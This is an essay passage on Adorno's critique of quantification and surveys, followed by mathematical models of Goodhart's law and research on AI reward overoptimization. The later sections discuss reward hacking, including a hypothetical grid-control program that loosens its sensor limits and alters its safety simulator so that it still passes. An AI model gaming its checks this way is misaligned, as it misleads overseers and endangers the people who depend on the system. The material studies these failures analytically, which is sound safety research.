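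Determinate negation is a way of criticising one concept at a time. Adorno's more constructive proposal was the constellation, a group of concepts arranged around a thing so that each brings out something the others miss. He compared it to opening a safe with a combination of numbers instead of a single key. His best example comes from Max Weber, whom he considered a rather positivistic scholar. Weber refused to begin his study of capitalism with a definition, because he thought the concept had to be put together gradually from pieces of historical reality and could be defined only at the end. The pieces included free labour, bookkeeping, a predictable legal system, and the separation of the household from the firm. A reader who sees how these fit together understands capitalism better than one who has learned that it means the pursuit of profit.

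Adorno doubted that Weber's list was complete, because he thought it neglected class. By Adorno's own argument, no list could be complete, since each added concept also leaves something out. He also warned against combining the concepts into one higher concept, because that would bring back the problem they were meant to solve.

### The object and suffering

Adorno thought the object determines whether one constellation is better than another, and he called this the priority of the object. He accepted that people know things only through their own concepts, but he thought the dependence was unequal, because anyone who thinks is also an object, with a body and a place in society, while an object need not think. He remarked that there could be a history of how human beings came to have selves, but not of how objects came to exist, because that history would have to deal with objects from the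 start.

This did not make Adorno an empiricist in the usual sense. He denied that objects simply present themselves to an observer, since they have histories and could be different from how they are. The man in the benefits file may be out of work because a factory closed. For Adorno, that history is part of what the man is, even though a careful inspection of him would not reveal it.

Suffering has a special place in the argument because people feel it whether or not they have a concept for it. "The need to give voice to suffering is the condition of all truth", Adorno wrote. He thought that pain, however private it seems, often comes from the way society is arranged, and so carries information about something outside the sufferer. Pain also involves a demand, because to be in pain is to want it to stop. He even said that the smallest trace of senseless suffering refutes any philosophy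 in which the world is already as reason requires.

Adorno needs this second kind of evidence because determinate negation works only if people claim more than they deliver. The jurist Hugo defended a slave code by pointing out how old it was. Such a code contains no claim that slaves are free, so a critic can't find a gap between claim and practice. But the slaves suffer, and on Adorno's account that is already a reason to think that things should be otherwise.

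Suffering is limited as evidence. It can show that something is wrong without showing what, and people in pain often blame the wrong cause. Adorno also thought that people were losing the capacity to suffer, to be happy, and to tell what matters from what does not. If he was right, critics can cite suffering as evidence against a society without having to accept contentment as evidence in its favour.

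### Habermas's objection

Jürgen Habermas, who had been Adorno's student and assistant, thought Adorno's critique of reason undermined itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he took *Dialectic of Enlightenment* to equate all reason with the calculation of means to ends, and reason with power. The book's own arguments would then be instruments of power too, and nobody would have grounds to believe them. He called this a performative contradiction, a conflict between what someone asserts and the act of asserting it, as when a person says aloud that he is not speaking. He added that such a critique has no foundation for its values and can only practise determinate negation case by case. In response, he described a second kind of reason, which people use when they try to reach an understanding and accept the better argument.

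One defence is that Adorno and Horkheimer never condemned reason as a whole. They wrote that freedom in society is inseparable from enlightened thinking and that they wanted to prepare a positive concept of enlightenment. Noppen (2012) reads the book as that preparation. Allen (2014) denies that there is a contradiction and says that the unresolved tension encourages readers to stay equally mindful of the dangers of enlightenment and their commitment to it. *Negative Dialectics* supports this reading. Adorno concedes there that his own method is still caught up in identity thinking and that he must keep correcting it, and he describes his aim as going beyond the concept by means of the concept.

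Others defend the book by reading it as a different kind of work. Honneth (2000) thinks it uses narrative and exaggeration to make readers see their society in a new way. Freyenhagen (2024) goes further, reading it as a fictional performance of the deadlocks in how modern people understand themselves. If Horkheimer and Adorno were not straightforwardly asserting that reason is domination, they did not contradict themselves. But an exaggeration cannot also serve as evidence, so on this reading the history of fear and sacrifice no longer explains why people take concepts for things.

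Habermas was right that determinate negation proceeds case by case, and Raymond Geuss (1981) defended Adorno's criticism of ideology for working this way. The simplest reply to Habermas is that such criticism does not need a theory of reason. A critic who points out that the wage worker cannot leave employers as a class needs only to know what people mean when they call the worker free, provided those people care whether the word is true. Where they don't care, Adorno can appeal only to the evidence of suffering, and Habermas's question about its foundation remains open.

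## What Adorno wrote about numbers and empirical research

In some passages, Adorno seems to reject measurement altogether. In a passage of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947) quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Horkheimer wrote that language in its scientific use must "resign itself to being calculation". Ten years later he called survey findings "drops in the ocean" compared with what a theory of society tries to understand. In *Negative Dialectics* (1966) he complained that people increasingly equate reason with the ability to quantify.

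Yet Adorno worked for two decades after the war at an institute that ran surveys, and he defended them in public. His hostile and friendly remarks about surveys sometimes appear in the same text, and his tone depended a good deal on whom he was arguing with.

### The 1952 defence of polling

Adorno's fullest defence of surveys is a 1952 lecture, included in *Epistemología y ciencias sociales* (2001), a Spanish collection of his writings on social science. He gave it at a conference on empirical research, which was still new in Germany. The Nazis had disliked opinion polling, and Adorno thought they had sensed something democratic in it. A poll resembles a secret ballot because it gives every opinion the same weight, and a representative sample doesn't favour the privileged. After 1945 the authorities also needed to know how refugees were living and how the bombing had affected social life.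 Ostrow's *A Public in Process* (2012) describes how the Frankfurt School and the Allensbach Institute, another centre of opinion research, responded to work that the occupation authorities had begun.

Adorno's opponents in the lecture were German sociologists who explained social facts by appeal to spirit or outlook. They might claim, for example, that country people resist new machinery because they are conservative by nature. Adorno proposed sending interviewers who knew farming and would keep asking questions when a farmer said he stayed out of love for his homeland. He also wanted them to look at the economics, since machinery may not pay on a farm below a certain size, and a farmer with cheap family labour may earn more there than he would in a city. Adorno did not think this would settle the matter, because people can have irrational attachments too. But sociologists who spoke of "rural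 man" were treating farmers as examples of a type, and in this case a survey would help to correct that.

Other critics called surveys mechanical and inhuman. Adorno replied that they were blaming the method for the state of the society it studied. He argued that economic laws operate regardless of what people intend, so it is an illusion to treat everything that happens in society as an expression of human meaning. He thought these supposedly inhuman methods were still more humane than making inhuman conditions look human.

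Adorno thought quantitative methods had limits. He found it absurd to count the words in a poem to find objective standards for it, but he was willing to count the psychological tricks in a demagogue's speech, which has hardly any logical structure to interpret. He also warned that researchers cannot predict political events as astronomers predict eclipses, because people can still decide for themselves. When Harry Truman won the 1948 American presidential election against the pollsters' forecasts, Adorno blamed the embarrassment partly on technical faults and partly on the public, which had mistaken a probable result for a certain one.

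In the lecture, Adorno also described how data changed his mind. His institute had taken part in an American study of prejudice in children. The researchers expected conventional children to be more prejudiced because earlier data had shown that conventional adults tended to be. They found instead that the "good" children, who gave their schools little trouble, were the unprejudiced ones. Adorno concluded that children who absorb authority early can later think independently of it, while those who don't absorb it keep accepting models from outside. He granted that listeners might find this no more plausible than the original hypothesis, since almost any result can seem obvious afterwards. His new explanation would need its own test, but he would have had no reason to give up the original hypothesis if he had thought numbers were worthless.

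### A correct finding that misleads

By 1957 Adorno thought that sociologists had begun to give surveys priority over theory. His essay "Sociology and Empirical Research", which appears in English in *The Positivist Dispute in German Sociology* (1976), by Adorno, Albert and colleagues, is therefore much more critical. Its main claim is that survey research has "an objectivity of the methods, not of what is investigated". Two teams that put the same questions to properly drawn samples will get similar percentages, so the procedure is reliable. But the percentages measure how people see themselves and their circumstances, and people may be wrong about both.

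Adorno's example is a questionnaire on musical taste that asks people to choose between "classical" and "popular". The finding that people listen in these categories is correct, since anyone who turns on a radio knows at once which kind of programme is playing. Adorno thought it was also misleading, because it suggests that the division is final or even natural. In his view, sociologists ought to ask how listeners came to hear music in this way, and whether sorting it in advance affects what they hear. Researchers who treat a piece of music merely as a stimulus and record the reactions cannot ask what the music itself offers or how listeners' habits relate to it.

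Nobody in this example is trying to raise a score on the questionnaire, but Adorno did think that researchers who take the existing state of things as given help to perpetuate it. If radio stations plan their schedules around the two categories, listeners will hear less music that fits neither, and the next survey may describe them even better. Goodhart's law concerns measures that become less accurate with use, whereas this questionnaire could become more accurate.

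In the essay, Adorno also objected that operational definitions involve a simple circle. If a researcher defines conservatism as a certain score on her own questionnaire, she cannot be wrong about who is conservative, because the score is the definition. Adorno added that researchers almost inevitably slip back into the ordinary meaning of the word when they discuss their results, which brings back the vagueness they wanted to remove. This is a fair criticism of a careless study. A careful researcher could check whether people with high scores also vote, argue and spend their money as conservatives usually do, though she would then be relying on the ordinary concept again.

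Adorno gave the example of a poll in which an overwhelming majority of workers say that they no longer consider themselves workers and that there is no such thing as a proletariat. He held that this would not prove them right. Researchers would have to compare the answers with the workers' actual position, including how much control they have over the machinery they use. But he thought the answers still mattered, because if no one knows any more that he is a worker, that changes what it is to be one, even if the economic definition still applies. Adorno adopted Hegel's remark that public opinion deserves to be respected and despised in equal measure. It deserves respect because even false beliefs are part of society, but nobody should assume that a common belief is true.

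This raises the worry that nothing workers say could refute Adorno's theory, since he could count those who say they are powerless as confirmation and those who deny it as deceived. The philosopher Karl Popper opened the positivist dispute with a lecture at Tübingen in 1961, to which Adorno replied. Popper said in the lecture that a proposed solution that is not open to criticism does not count as scientific, at least for the time being. Part of Adorno's view meets that standard, because researchers can find out who owns a factory and who can dismiss whom. Adorno also accepted that rigorous studies can refute social theories, and mentioned as an example the philosopher Max Scheler's claims about typical lower-class ways of thinking.

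Adorno's claims about society as a whole are harder to defend. He wrote that empirical methods cannot in principle grasp this whole, and that a theorist should take little comfort when events turn out as the theory suggested. But if a successful forecast is only weak evidence for a theory, it is hard to see why a failed one should be stronger evidence against it.

### Counting and comparing in *Negative Dialectics*

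In *Negative Dialectics* Adorno gave numbers a place, but a subordinate one. The main passage is a short section titled in English *The Qualitative Moment of Rationality* (Adorno, 1966), where he argues that reasoning requires people to tell things apart as well as group them under a common name. Officials counting the unemployed, for instance, must first decide whether to include a man who sells a few loaves to his neighbours, and they cannot settle that by arithmetic.

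Adorno found support in Plato, who made mathematics a model for philosophy but considered dividing things into kinds as important as collecting them under a general concept. In the *Phaedrus*, Plato compares good division to cutting a body at its natural joints, which a bad butcher fails to do. Judgement is needed again after the counting. Adorno wrote that a quantified finding has a point only when somebody translates it back into qualitative terms, and that "the knowledge-goals of statistics itself are qualitative". If unemployment has risen by two percentage points, for example, somebody still has to say what this means for the people who have lost their jobs.

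A statistician could accept nearly all of this, because Adorno is criticizing the view that reason is nothing but quantifying, which few people would defend in those words. With the image of the butcher he demands more, since an exact count can still split up things that belong together. But he gives no rule for finding the joints. He warns that reason becomes unreason when it damages its object, without explaining how someone using the figures would notice the damage.

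Later in the book, Adorno argues that simply abolishing the exchange principle, out of respect for qualities that no number can capture, would give people an excuse to return to very old injustices. People are promised equal value in exchange and don't get it, but if they stopped comparing things at all, they would lose the promise too. They would be left with open violence and expropriation, or in his own time with "the naked privilege of monopolies and cliques".

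The baker's assistant has to compare hours to complain that three of them went unpaid. If everybody agreed that each person's labour was too individual to compare, his employer could pay him anything, and he would have no figure to support an objection. Adorno therefore wanted the ideal of free and fair exchange to become real.

Adorno also claimed that once no one had to give up part of their labour for nothing, society would have moved beyond exchange and identifying thought. This is hard to follow, because a fair trade between a baker and a weaver would still treat an hour of baking as equal to an hour of weaving. He may have seen this problem, since he says in the same passage that he distrusts any ideal of equality that leaves no room for qualitative difference.

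### Surveys as criticism

In *Opinion Research and Publicness* (1964), Adorno noted that pollsters' techniques came from market research and that they asked about candidates much as they would ask about brands. He also gave pollsters a political task, which was to find out whether citizens had the information they needed to make sensible decisions. For example, a pollster who asked people what they knew about a new law, as well as whether they supported it, might discover that most supporters had been misled about what it does. Her results would amount to a criticism of the press, whether or not she meant them to. Adorno's condition was that pollsters should not treat their data as the final truth, because the institutions that form opinion have already shaped the answers.

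By the end of Adorno's life, many people believed that the Frankfurt School had no use for empirical research. His 1968 lectures may have encouraged this belief, since he insisted in them that sociology belonged to philosophy. In a piece from 1969, the year he died, Adorno replied that no sensible social researcher could want to do without empirical work, and that the disagreement was about how to interpret it. He pointed out that Aristotle had compared the constitutions of Greek city-states and that Marx had worked on a survey of workers. He saw quantitative methods as a means to an end, and thought a sociology that only presented figures was sterile.

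Adorno had a practical reason for saying this. The sociologist René König had proposed to separate "social philosophy", including critical theory, from sociology proper, and Adorno feared that his side would then lose the money for fieldwork, which was expensive. This is some reason to read the 1969 piece with caution, but it agrees with the lecture he gave seventeen years earlier.

In the same piece, Adorno also explained what he wanted researchers to do differently. For example, they could ask the members of an association how loyal they felt, and then examine whether the association still did anything useful. If members remained devoted to an organization that had lost its purpose, researchers would learn more from that mismatch than from the loyalty figures alone. Adorno admitted that he often had to choose between findings that were indisputable but trivial and findings that mattered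 but broke the rules of method. He preferred the second kind and defended his own scale of authoritarian attitudes on that basis. This preference is risky because a finding that would be important if true may be false.

### Which objections a better measure could meet

Many of Adorno's complaints concern particular instruments. Direct questions, for example, record only what people are willing and able to say, and polls give a powerful person's opinion the same weight as anyone else's. Better methods can deal with such faults. Adorno recommended indirect questions, long interviews and group discussions, and he noted that researchers could study key groups separately, although statistics alone could not tell them which groups were key. His remarks on measuring culture, which come from his quarrel with the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld over radio research, raise the harder question of whether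 some things can be measured at all.

One of Adorno's complaints comes close to Goodhart's law, although he does not describe it as a measure displacing a goal. In an essay on teamwork in social research, he describes how researchers test a questionnaire before the main study and drop any question that fails to divide respondents clearly into groups. This tends to remove the subtle questions, which often contain the best ideas in the study, and keep the crude ones. The researchers want insight, but they select questions by a statistic that they can calculate, and the selection removes much of the insight.

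Adorno also objected to treating a result as final. A more accurate questionnaire would not solve this problem, since the one about classical and popular music was already accurate. Researchers would have to study something else, such as how radio stations and record companies came to use the two categories. They could use numbers for some of this work, for instance to compare listeners in countries with different kinds of broadcasting. But somebody would still have to interpret the answers, and could again mistake them for facts of nature.

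Adorno's most radical objection is to a society that makes people measurable. When the biologist Alfred Kinsey published statistics on Americans' sexual behaviour, many readers were outraged that he had treated people like specimens. Adorno thought their outrage was the strongest argument in Kinsey's favour. He argued that counting reactions describes people correctly where social pressure has reduced them to mere reactions, and that such methods succeed only because of that pressure. Better measures could not resolve this objection, because more accurate predictions of people's behaviour would give him more reason to object.

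However, stable statistics are not in themselves a sign of pressure. Suppose 10,000 people each decide independently whether to listen to an opera on the radio, with a 30 per cent chance of listening. The share who listen will fall between 29 and 31 per cent about 97 times in 100. If they all copied one person instead, the share would be either zero or 100 per cent, which is much harder to predict. Adorno needs evidence that people have become alike, and a steady total does not provide it. In 1952 he said that research had found people to be less different from one another than individualists believed. Researchers could check whether that is true, and whether people have become more alike, by measuring how much they vary.

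Adorno wrote in 1957 that a liberated society would use statistics to administer consumer goods and not people. This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 1966 about fair exchange. A society that wanted to ensure nobody lost part of their labour would presumably have to keep some count of the hours people worked, and he does not explain how it could do so without measuring people.

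## Mathematical models of when a proxy fails

Mathematical models of Goodhart's law describe what happens when somebody tries hard to raise a measure, which Adorno hardly discussed. In the simplest of them, the measure is inaccurate but omits nothing in particular.

### Ability and luck

Suppose a university admits applicants by exam score, and each score is the applicant's ability plus luck on the day. Ability and luck are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. An applicant who scores 4 points above average is about 55 times as likely to be 2 points above average in both ability and luck as to be 4 points above in ability with average luck, because one extreme deviation is much rarer than two moderate ones. The average ability of applicants with that score is 2 points above the average for all applicants.

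*Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper that compares Goodhart's law with the uncertainty principle in physics, gives the general rule that the genuine share of a gain in score equals the square of the correlation between score and value. This share is one half when ability and luck vary equally. If luck had half the standard deviation of ability, the share would be 80 per cent, and a score of 4 would predict an ability of 3.2.

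The exam therefore overstates the ability of the people who score highest. But a score of 6 still predicts more ability than a score of 4, so the university should keep admitting the highest scorers. The paper's conclusion that only better proxies help, not stronger optimization, goes further than its formula supports, because the genuine gain in that formula keeps growing with the score.

### Four varieties

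Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional variety of Goodhart's law, and they think it is unavoidable when the measure is inexact. Their other varieties are extremal, causal and adversarial.

In the extremal variety, a relationship that holds under ordinary conditions breaks down at the extremes. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so its highest readings no longer predict damage to buildings the way its ordinary readings do. Similarly, a straight line fitted to a slight curve works well in the range researchers observed but badly outside it, and selecting for high values leads outside that range.

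The causal variety occurs when acting on a measure changes what produced it. A company may choose a site for windmills because the wind there is strong, then build so many that they slow the wind. This can happen even if the company understood the wind correctly beforehand. The collapse of the British money figures in the 1970s probably fits best here, because the Bank of England's reform changed how banks behaved. However, Manheim and Garrabrant warn that their categories do not match Goodhart's original remark.

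Adversarial cases involve other people with goals of their own. Sometimes these people know which measure an official will use and exploit it without being offered a reward. In other cases the official creates the problem by paying for results. In one story, which may be a legend, a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India led people to breed cobras. Similarly, the contractors in Texarkana taught the answers to the test that determined their pay.

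Several kinds of proxy failure can occur together, and they call for different responses. A longer exam would reduce the effect of luck on the scores, but it would not stop applicants from buying the questions in advance.

### Rare and enormous errors

If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones almost never occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) kept the model in which a score is value plus independent error, but varied how common large errors are. They call Goodhart's law weak if pushing the measure further becomes useless, and strong if it becomes harmful.

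When value and error both follow bell curves, they found only a very weak effect. As selection becomes stricter, the correlation between score and value among the top scorers fades extremely slowly, and their average value keeps rising. They then limited value to a range from 0 to 1 and used an exponential distribution for errors, which makes large errors somewhat more common. In this case, average value rises for a while and then levels off. If errors instead follow a power law, under which huge errors are rare but far from negligible, average value rises at first and then drops sharply.

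In an invented example, a clerk types 1,000 applicants' exam marks, all between 10 and 99, into a file and mistakenly puts an extra 1 in front of five random marks, so that 57 becomes 157. If the university takes the top 100 entries, it gets the five applicants whose marks were mistyped and the 95 best of the rest. If it takes the top five, all of them are applicants with mistyped marks, and they are probably about average.

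In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law case, too, average value falls only to what a random choice would give. Selection can do worse than chance only if errors are related to value, for example if the weakest applicants also cheat the most. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed such a case, in which expected value falls without limit even though the errors average zero at each level of value. A relationship between value and error does not have this effect when extremes of both are very rare.

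When value also has extremes, the result depends on whether they are larger than the error's. If a few scientific papers matter thousands of times more than the rest, and mistakes in counting citations are modest, the most cited papers may be an excellent choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that in such cases the correlation between proxy and value at the top approaches 1.

They also give a rough rule for the dangerous distributions. Selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and value. Even with a high correlation of 0.9, the limit is about 48 per cent. A correlation of 0.99 lowers it to 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. An ordinary correlation is therefore a poor guide to what will happen under strong selection, because it is weak evidence about the few cases at the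 top.

The same division appears in a common method of training chatbots. Developers build a reward score from people's judgements and train the system to raise it, with a penalty that keeps the system close to the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when large errors in the reward are rare enough, loosening the penalty can make the system arbitrarily useful. When large errors are more common, some versions of the system can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

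### Features that the proxy omits

Adorno's subject was omission, which is a different fault from inaccuracy. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a proxy that leaves out some of what matters. They describe the world as a list of numerical features and assume that more of any feature is better. Resources are limited, so the features cannot all be at their maximum at once, and each feature has a minimum value. A person gives a machine a proxy based on only some of the features, and the machine changes the world step by step to increase the proxy's value.

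Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of the content and the well-being of the community. The true objective is the sum of these four values. To represent users' limited attention, the model requires the squares of the values to add up to no more than 100. If no value can fall below zero, the sum is highest when each value is 5, for a total of 20.

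Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and measuring variety takes a lot of resources, so the designers tell the system to maximize revenue and engagement quality. If the proxy is the sum of those two, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. In a simulation, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the true objective rose, levelled off and then fell.

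They proved that whenever the process settles into a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. If some variety remained, for example, the system could reduce it slightly and use the users' freed attention to earn more revenue. Its score could still rise, so the process would not have finished.

This proof requires that the features compete for the same resources. If variety used no resources, the system would gain nothing by reducing it. The proof holds even if nobody cheats and revenue is measured accurately.

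Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that an outcome with the omitted features at their minimum may still be the best one available. Suppose true value is x + 2y, the proxy is y alone, and x and y can add up to at most 5. Maximizing the proxy gives 5 of y and none of x, which is worth 10, more than any other division. Ignoring x does no harm here, even though x has value, because the resources are always better spent on y.

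Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a condition called compactness to identify when maximizing a proxy causes harm. Roughly, it means that continuing to change the world in one direction will eventually either exhaust the available resources or make things arbitrarily bad. This tends to be true when each extra unit of revenue is worth less than the one before and requires giving up more of everything else. They proved that if the condition holds, and some feature omitted from the proxy can fall low enough, maximizing the proxy will push the true objective below any chosen level.

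### Neth's criticism

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth accepts the theorem about omitted features but thinks compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. The condition is too weak because the harm depends on how low the floors are. If variety can fall only slightly, the floor may stop the system before it does much damage. The condition is also too strong because it excludes every case with a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies surely fail in those cases too.

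He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state where true value is at its highest, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Maximizing the proxy puts every omitted feature at its floor, so under this condition it cannot lead to the best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its floor now, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

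Neth's own example has two features, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, and the proxy is x, perhaps because nobody knows how to measure beauty. Neither feature can be negative, and the feasible states are those where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses up twice as much of that limit as the last. True value is highest when x and y are equal. Each term is then 10, so x and y are each about 3.32 and true value is about 6.64.

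An optimizer that maximizes only x will reduce y to zero. That leaves 19 for 2^x, so x and the true value are both about 4.25. Minimal Balance holds here from any starting point, because the best state contains plenty of beauty.

Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6. Any state without beauty is worth at most 4.25, so Actual Balance holds, and maximizing the proxy lowers true value from 6 to 4.25. If the world starts at (2, 2), which is worth 4, Actual Balance fails because a state without beauty can be worth more than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then raises true value from 4 to 4.25.

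The optimizer's route also matters, although Neth's conditions don't specify it. An optimizer that starts at (2, 2) and keeps beauty at 2 for as long as it can will first reach (4, 2), which is worth 6. Gaining the last quarter of a point of happiness then eliminates both points of beauty. People who compared only the start and the end would call this a modest success, but stopping at (4, 2) would have been much better.

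Neth supports Actual Balance by suggesting that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and that people who cannot measure everything should hesitate to change it radically. This is plausible for a decent school, where some of what the tests ignore is going well, but much less plausible in a famine, where a government that cared only about the grain supply might still improve matters. The condition also comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it includes the premise that losing the omitted feature would be worse than the present. The theorem does show that a determined optimizer will eventually remove that feature, but not how long that would take.

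### What the models take for granted

All of these models represent what matters with numbers, and a reader of Adorno might reject them for that reason, but Neth's conditions require less numerical structure than they seem to. Compactness requires a scale of value on which the sizes of differences are meaningful, as they are on a temperature scale. Actual Balance requires only a ranking from better to worse, and some states may be impossible to compare. Minimal Balance requires only knowing which states are best.

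So a critic could deny that happiness and beauty share a unit and still accept that a world without beauty would be worse than this one. Adorno was willing to make judgements of that kind, for example about suffering. But the model treats the amount of each feature as a number, even where the judgement about the whole is only a ranking, and Adorno could object that beauty does not come in amounts.

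The models also assume that the goal stays the same, so they exclude what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which people start to care about the score for its own sake. Neth mostly leaves out uncertainty and does not model people who respond strategically to the proxy, though many of the classic stories about Goodhart's law involve such people.

### How much a designer would have to specify

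One response to omission is to describe the goal more fully. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to calculate how much a designer would have to specify before a very capable system could safely pursue the goal as described. They considered systems that receive rewards for outcomes, however they achieve them, and that know their environment well enough to find the best way to earn those rewards.

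They argue that catastrophe in this setting results from competence. A robot with random control settings will probably fall over and lie there, whereas a superintelligent robot pursuing a randomly chosen goal will rearrange the world to suit that goal, which is likely to be terrible for everyone else. Their practical example is a program that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing safety simulations. Sensors cause most outages by triggering a protective shutdown, so the program loosens the sensors' limits. It then alters the simulator so that it still passes, which leaves the grid open to a catastrophic blackout.

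A designer can forbid either trick once somebody has thought of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list. Marklund and colleagues proved a lower limit on the information a safe reward must contain. The limit is roughly the information needed to pick out one acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of acceptable outcomes the designer has to supply. The designer has to supply more than one because the system may be unable to bring about most of them.

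The size of the limit depends heavily on the values assumed. Suppose that pursuing an arbitrary goal scores close to zero (0.001 in the formula), that safety requires a score of 0.5, and that a capable system could bring about any given outcome with a probability of one in a million. The formula then requires about 4 million bits, or only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure because they think specifying one outcome of the program's work might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of them.

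Their proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. People's judgements don't fit this assumption, since anyone who knows that one blackout is bad can guess that the next will be too. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the proof to groups of outcomes that have the same value. They argue that grouping hardly helps if similar outcomes are all attainable or all unattainable together. But a group could be as broad as "the power stays on and nobody is hurt", which a capable system could nearly always achieve. If everything in such a group were equally good, the second quantity would fall almost to zero. The theorem is therefore a good reason to doubt long lists of rules, but a weaker reason to doubt that designers can convey a general aim.

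### Measures that change what they measure

Radio stations that follow a survey like the one Adorno criticized may make the survey more accurate. Machine learning researchers study similar loops as performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the behaviour it is about. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) compares ordinary training to a search for the lowest point in a landscape that stays still. If a system's recommendations change what its users do, the landscape moves during the search.

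Suppose a radio station gives popular music the share of airtime that it expects listeners to want, and that airtime affects what they want. Suppose also that the percentage of listeners who prefer popular music is 20 plus 0.7 times its percentage of the airtime. The station starts by giving popular music half the airtime and finds that 55 per cent of listeners prefer it. It then raises the airtime to 55 per cent, and the share of listeners who prefer popular music rises to 58.5 per cent. Both figures keep rising until they reach about 67 per cent, where the station's forecast is correct.

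The forecasts improve every year partly because the listeners change, so a statistician who checked only the forecasts could not tell whether the station had found out what people had wanted before it began.

Loops of this kind can also make a measure fail badly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends one item at a time, asks the user whether the next should be higher or lower on a single scale, and adjusts. The user's taste drifts towards what the system has already shown. The simulated designers test 100,000 versions of the system but underestimate the drift, because they assume the user's original taste counts for as much as 50 past items when it counts for only 5.

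The test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the true scores, yet the version that did best in the test had a true score of only 986, compared with about 56,500 for the best available version. The two researchers present this as an illustration, not as evidence about real platforms. Even the true score in their simulation measures how well each item matches the user's taste at that point, so it does not count it as a loss when the system changes that taste, the effect that would have concerned Adorno most.

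### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to measure what matters. Neth suggests comparing the value given up to do this with the value lost by using the proxy. In his example, the best state has a value of about 6.64 and the proxy's optimum 4.25, so it would be worth giving up to about 2.4 units of value to find and pursue the true objective. But people usually use proxies because they do not know how to measure everything that matters, and then they cannot calculate this loss either. Using several proxies at once helps somewhat, though they may all omit the same feature.

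Limiting optimization pressure is easier. Developers can stop training early or penalize a system for moving far from its starting point. Marklund and colleagues proved what they call Goldilocks' Law, which states that, unless all uninformed ways of acting are equally good, optimizing some proxy with a moderate level of pressure does better than no optimization, however little information the designer can convey. The theorem does not specify that level, and a system under less pressure may also do less good.

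Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimization as a matter of principle. They think the harmful form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the normal case. This is a judgement about the errors in real systems and does not follow from the theorems, since El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found cases in which more optimization pressure does no harm. If nobody can locate the breaking point, the limit is also hard to set, because developers cannot tell how far below that point they are.

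A third possibility is to prevent the system from changing anything the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that if the omitted features stay constant, a suitable proxy rises only when true value rises. In the recommendation example, the system could increase revenue only in ways that left variety and well-being unchanged. Someone would have to protect many features without knowing what they are, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit is difficult.

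Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that designers can eventually reach the best state by changing the proxy along the way. At each stage, the designers work out how much true value would change if they moved a little of the limited resources to or from each feature. They then write a proxy for the two features with the largest and smallest effects and hold everything else constant, so that resources move to where they do the most good. Neth objects that this procedure requires the designers to measure every feature and its effect on true value, and that designers who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

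Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a weaker guarantee for cases where the designers cannot hold the other features constant. The proxy should cover the features that matter most at the moment, and the system must never waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. Without the assumption about waste, the system might destroy a great deal of variety for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

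Neth also rejects the suggestion from decision theory that a person or machine need only have consistent preferences. For example, someone who prefers a to b and b to c should also prefer a to c. But an AI system could satisfy every such rule and still have dreadful preferences.

He is more favorable toward a strategy he calls chill optimization. People build the best proxy they can, watch whether things are improving overall, and stop and try a new proxy when things get worse. They don't have to quantify true value, and the strategy would have worked in his example for anyone who noticed the decline after (4, 2). It may not lead to the best state, and it assumes that an AI system will let people switch it off. People also have to recognize a decline in something they cannot measure and work out whether the proxy caused it. If the effects are delayed, people may continue long after they should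 have stopped.

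## Experiments on AI systems trained against imperfect rewards

The theorems about proxy failure depend on assumptions about errors and omitted features that are hard to check in a real system. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing the true objective themselves, training a system only on the proxy, and recording its score on each.

### A gold score that rises and falls

Developers usually train a chatbot using scores from a second program, called a reward model, which has learned to predict which of two answers people prefer. Finding out when people stop liking the chatbot's answers would take many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They used its preferences on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, which served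 as proxies, and treated the gold model's score as the true objective.

They raised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers to a question, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the chatbot itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To measure how far either method had moved the answers from their starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

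- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

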